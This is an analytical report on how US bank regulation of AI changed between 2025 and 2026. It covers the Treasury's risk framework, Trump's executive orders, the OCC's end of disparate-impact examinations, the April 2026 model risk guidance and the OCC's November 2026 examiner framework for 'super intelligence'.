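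The Treasury released an AI lexicon and the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework on 19 February 2026, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). Calling it the Treasury's framework is a little misleading, because the department's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* credits a group of regulators and industry executives. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes a description of the framework as "industry-led", with more than 100 financial institutions taking part, and KPMG attributes it to the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry organisation.

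A bank using the framework first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. It then turns to a matrix of 230 control objectives, the results its controls should achieve. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that the matrix sorts these objectives by stage of adoption, so a bank just starting out need not attempt them all. The framework is not binding, but ZwillGen expects it to become an important reference in examinations even if no regulator formally adopts it. KPMG lists the 2011 model risk guidance among the framework's sources, and the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced that guidance two months after the framework's release, so part of the framework soon needed updating.

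The Treasury presented both documents as support for Trump's AI Action Plan and did not mention Biden's order. But in March 2024 it had promised to work on a common lexicon and a financial version of the NIST framework. It had also promised work on fraud data, explainability, data standards and digital identity, all subjects of the further resources it planned in 2026. By December 2024 the Treasury was working with two bodies, one of regulators and one of industry, to set up a steering group on issues from the March report. In 2026 the same two bodies were the partners in the group that produced the framework.

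This is probably the order's most durable effect on finance, though the Treasury might have done similar work without it. The department had published a report on banks' use of cloud computing in February 2023 and that May had set up a group with industry to follow up on it, months before Biden signed the order.

The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* stressed practical tools over "prescriptive requirements". Neither it nor the announcement of the framework mentioned three other proposals from 2024: nutrition labels, guidance on testing for discriminatory effects, and new powers over vendors. The labels may still be part of the planned work on data and transparency, but Treasury appears to have dropped the other two as priorities.

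The problems behind the 2024 proposals persisted. The U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) summarises a roundtable on 7 April 2026 at which participants reported difficulty validating generative AI by traditional methods and keeping people involved in the decisions of agentic AI, which can act with some autonomy. Firms were responding with risk limits, scenario analysis and real-time monitoring, sometimes with the help of AI agents. Participants also said that access to data and its cost still constrained firms, particularly smaller ones. FSOC and the Treasury planned to use the discussion to recommend ways to remove barriers to innovation, while the working group continued to monitor risks to stability.

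### Executive Order 14409

Trump gave the Treasury a larger role in AI security on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with willing AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. In 2024 the Treasury had warned that AI could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders could repair them. The clearinghouse addresses that danger but does not pool the fraud data that small banks lacked.

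Trump did more for small banks in section 2(c), where he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure, including community banks, to obtain cybersecurity tools. Where appropriate, those tools could include "covered frontier models", meaning AI models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the government.

The Treasury and the defence and homeland security departments also had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for such models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. A bank that became a partner could look for weaknesses in its own systems before attackers had the same model. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. He did not mention the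 OCC in the order or address how banks should validate and explain the AI they use.

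## The revocation and the rules that followed, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation itself did not change national banks' obligations. The changes that mattered to them came later, when the president issued other orders and regulators rewrote their own guidance.

### Which order revoked it

Sources disagree about which of two executive orders revoked Biden's. In its database of AI policies, the OECD (2026) attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179 and dates that order to 20 January. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump also wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" Executive Order 14179.

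Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (2025) on 20 January. Section 2 revokes 78 Biden actions, including Executive Order 14110, which is listed as item (ggg).

Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed on 23 January and has no clause revoking Biden's order. The confusion probably comes from its opening section, where Trump wrote that it "revokes certain existing AI policies". But in section 5 he referred to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", so he was treating the revocation as already done. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, he confirmed that Executive Order 14148 had revoked it. Congress printed the letter with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump was reporting under the laws on national emergencies because Biden's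 order had amended an older declaration of emergency over cyberattacks.

### Why the bank rules survived

Trump used both orders to start reviews of what officials had done under Biden's order. In Executive Order 14179, he told three White House advisers to find any action "taken pursuant to" Biden's order that might obstruct American dominance in AI. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise Memorandum M-24-10, the basis for the Federal Reserve's compliance plan.

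The reviewers had very little to review in bank supervision, because the main guidance on models and vendors was older than the order and Biden had only encouraged the OCC to consider acting.

The more basic reason is that the OCC supervises banks and issues rules and guidance under powers from Congress, so withdrawing a President's request does not withdraw anything the OCC has issued under those powers. Both of Trump's orders include the usual clause preserving "the authority granted by law" to each agency. Ending the home-valuation rule would have taken a new rulemaking, and removing most of its controls would also have taken an act of Congress, because the Dodd-Frank Act requires them. Guidance is much easier to remove, because the OCC can rescind it with a bulletin, as it later did.

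### From encouragement to command

Biden's order had exempted the OCC from its requirements by excluding the independent agencies listed in 44 U.S.C. 3502(5). In February 2025, Trump's order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025) used the same list to bring the OCC under White House regulatory review. The order states that earlier administrations let "so-called" independent agencies operate with minimal presidential supervision. It amended Clinton's Executive Order 12866 to require these agencies to send significant proposed and final regulations to the White House for review before publishing them.

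The order also gave the White House several less formal ways to influence the OCC. The heads of independent agencies must regularly consult the budget office and two White House policy councils, appoint a White House liaison, and submit their strategic plans for clearance. The budget office sets performance standards for them. Employees need permission to advance a legal interpretation that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's, and Trump explicitly extended this rule to guidance. A Comptroller who wanted to explain how fair-lending law applies to a scoring model would now have to check that the White House agreed with that interpretation of the law.

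Trump exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. He also let the budget office restrict how agencies spend their appropriations, which probably matters little to the OCC because it receives none.

A second order dealt much more directly with the content of bank rules. On 19 May 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14405, *Integrating Financial Technology Innovation Into Regulatory Frameworks* (Federal Register, 2026). It required the heads of six financial regulators, including the OCC, to review their regulations, guidance and supervisory practices within 90 days for anything that unduly impedes technology firms from working with banks or obtaining charters. Within 180 days, by 15 November, they had to "take steps to encourage innovation" in consultation with the President's economic policy assistant. The order only "requested" that the Federal Reserve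 do the same.

Biden's 2023 order also distinguished commands from requests, but it only made a request of the OCC. Firmer wording might have named an official, required a review and set a date, as the 2026 order does. The 2026 order supports the view that Biden could have required the OCC to consider AI and chose not to, though no court has ruled on its instruction to the OCC.

The order concerns financial technology generally and does not mention AI, but its definition of a fintech firm would cover many companies that sell AI to banks. The 2023 guidance on third parties is an obvious candidate for a review of obstacles to partnerships. That guidance appears to have remained in place at least until early November, since the OCC's web page for its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) still linked to it among the agency's most requested documents.

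### The end of disparate-impact examinations

The clearest case of a presidential order changing how the OCC examines banks concerns lending discrimination. Lawyers call it disparate treatment when a lender treats applicants differently because of a characteristic such as race. Under the theory of disparate impact, a lender can also be liable for a neutral policy that harms one group much more than others, if the policy lacks adequate justification.

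The distinction matters for AI because a model can produce disparities that nobody at the bank intended. For example, a scoring model that is not given applicants' ethnicity but gives heavy weight to the length of their credit history might turn down a much larger share of one ethnic group. An examiner looking for disparate impact could ask whether the bank needs that feature and whether another model would predict defaults equally well with a smaller gap. If the examiner looked only for disparate treatment, the question would be whether the bank had used ethnicity or a stand-in for it, and the examiner might find nothing wrong.

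On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability. In the bulletin *Fair Lending* (2025), issued on 14 July, the OCC announced that it had removed disparate impact from its fair-lending handbook and told examiners to stop examining for it. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC removes disparate impact from bank examinations* (2025) described the change as part of carrying out Trump's order.

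According to Orrick's *OCC removes reference to disparate impact for examiners* (2025), the OCC told examiners not to request or review even a bank's own analysis of its disparate-impact risk. If a bank tests its lending model and finds a troubling gap between groups, the OCC may therefore never see the result. In December 2023, the OCC had warned that AI trained on records of past discrimination could perpetuate that discrimination.

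The OCC's bulletin changed what examiners look for but could not change the law. The CFPB went further in April 2026 with a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule removed the "effects test", the regulation's version of disparate impact, effective 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, objects that the provision dated from 1977 and that the bureau had contradicted 50 years of consistent authority. The bureau maintains that the Act never covered disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

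Banks would be unwise to stop testing their models, because a national bank could pass its OCC examination and still be sued over a model it uses. Mondaq notes that disparate-impact liability remains under many state laws and under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages. The National Law Review adds that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs may still bring disparate-impact claims.

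### The model risk guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. In Bulletin 2026-13 the OCC also rescinded its 2021 handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The OCC had explained how its expectations applied to AI mainly in the handbook. The rescission also withdrew the handbook's advice that a bank should thoroughly understand how a model reaches significant decisions, such as whether to grant credit.

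The new guidance still deals with development, validation, monitoring, governance and products from vendors. The regulators narrowed it in several other ways:

- A model is now a "complex" quantitative method. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic does not count, and neither does software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.
- The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.
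- Failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism".
- Generative and agentic AI fall outside its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

A bank that ignored the 2011 guidance could expect its examiner to object. Under the promise about supervisory criticism, an examiner should no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The examiner could presumably still object if bad modelling made the bank unsafe or led it to break the law, since the duties to operate safely and comply with the law come from statute.

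Bankers had good reason to want generative AI left out of the guidance, because the usual validation tests suit language models poorly. American Banker reported that the American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation. The same article argued that forcing language models into a framework built for statistical models had created uncertainty and slowed careful adoption. It objected only that the regulators had removed these systems from the framework without saying what should replace it.

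The article gave a reason to doubt that the exclusion would free banks from scrutiny. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though the regulators called it guidance. Calling the 2026 document guidance may likewise not stop examiners from asking how a bank controls its AI. The exclusion could leave banks facing the same questions with less idea of which answers examiners would accept.

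The regulators promised to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned in mid-May, and it is unclear whether they issued it later. Five regulators had made a similar request to banks about AI in 2021. Even a prompt new request would have only collected opinions, and banks would still have had to wait for guidance based on them.

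### Super intelligence and the examiner framework

The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", or SI. The term means AI, not machines far more capable than people. In Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had put the choice of name to his social media followers.

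The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term incorporates Congress's existing definition of AI and does not change earlier statutes, regulations or contracts. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new statutory definition, so the scope of the term may change. In the framework, the OCC (2026) defined SI as the technologies previously called AI together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", though the quoted phrase makes no practical difference to examiners.

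The OCC wrote the framework mainly for generative and agentic AI, the systems it had left out in April, and pointed examiners back to the April guidance for other models. It grouped sixteen components under six pillars:

- purpose, meaning what the system or agent may do;
- risk, meaning the consequences if its output or action is wrong;
- control, which covers ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions;
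- oversight, which covers who monitors it and who is accountable;
- resilience, or the bank's ability to contain a failure and keep working;
- assurance, meaning evidence that the controls continue to work.

A bank can classify a system by what happens if it fails, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

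The framework also distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before the system takes it, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may choose between them based on the volume of work and how easily it can reverse a mistake. The firm also mentions approval at "meaningful lifecycle gates". These closely resemble the gates Hsu proposed in 2024, though that doesn't show that the OCC took the idea from Hsu.

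The OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A chatbot that gives customers false information about fees creates a compliance risk, and a bad scoring model creates a credit risk. Banks already manage both. This approach avoids an isolated AI department that knows little about lending, but it could make it harder for a bank to notice that one vendor's model is causing problems in several departments. The OCC partly addressed this by suggesting that examiners trace how AI affects several kinds of risk, but it did not require banks to add those risks together.

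The OCC insisted that the framework creates no new expectations. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not even expected to use it to assess their own AI. The OCC's position is hard to accept entirely, because a bank's compliance staff will read a public list of what examiners may consider and prepare for it. Morrison Foerster also thinks the framework gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. The framework is much more informative than the April bulletin about good control of AI agents, but it gives no minimum standard that a bank could use to judge when it has done enough.

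### One bank, two products

Suppose a national bank with $50 billion in assets buys two products from the same vendor. One is a conventional machine-learning model that scores credit card applicants. The other is a customer-service agent, built on a large language model, that answers questions and can waive late fees. The table shows the main federal rules and guidance for each product. The two January 2025 dates share a column because none of the listed rules or guidance changed between them.

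| | 19 and 21 January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the scoring model | 2011 guidance, 2021 handbook and 1997 credit-scoring bulletin | April 2026 guidance, with no criticism merely for departing from it |
| Discrimination by the scoring model | Equal Credit Opportunity Act; examiners could look for disparate impact | Same Act; neither OCC examinations nor Regulation B covers disparate impact |
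| Controlling the agent | 2021 handbook, according to the risk of the task | Outside the April 2026 guidance; examiners may use the November framework |
| Dealing with the vendor | 2023 third-party guidance | 2023 third-party guidance |

On 19 January 2025, an examiner could have asked for the bank's independent validation of the scoring model, evidence that managers understood how it reached its decisions, and any analysis of its effects on different groups. The handbook listed chatbots among banks' uses of AI but gave few details that would help an examiner review the agent, which could waive fees. The bank remained responsible for both products, whatever the vendor had promised.

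The revocation of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 did not change what OCC examiners could ask banks, so compliance officers had nothing new to learn.

By December 2026 the bank still had to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. The April guidance still recommended that a bank this size validate its scoring model. But managers who skipped a recommended test had less to fear from the OCC, and its examiners would no longer ask about disparate impact, though a state attorney general might.

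By contrast, the agent now faced more detailed scrutiny. An examiner might ask which accounts the agent could reach, how large a fee it could waive without approval, and how staff would stop it if it began waiving every fee. The bank might also have to show how it would serve customers if the vendor's system went down. The bank could use the Treasury's voluntary framework of February 2026 to prepare, but neither that framework nor the OCC's set a limit on how many wrong answers were acceptable.

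A bank with $5 billion in assets would generally have even less guidance to use, because the regulators expect the April guidance to be most relevant to banks with at least $30 billion. It could spend less on paperwork, as the regulators partly intended, but it would have to rely on the 2023 guidance when it questioned its vendor.

The vendor could also add a language model that read applicants' bank statements and passed its conclusions to the scoring model. The April guidance would then apply to the scoring model but not to the language model. The OCC describes the November framework only as "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI, so an examiner could draw on both documents. The bank would have to decide for itself how to test a credit decision that depended on both models.
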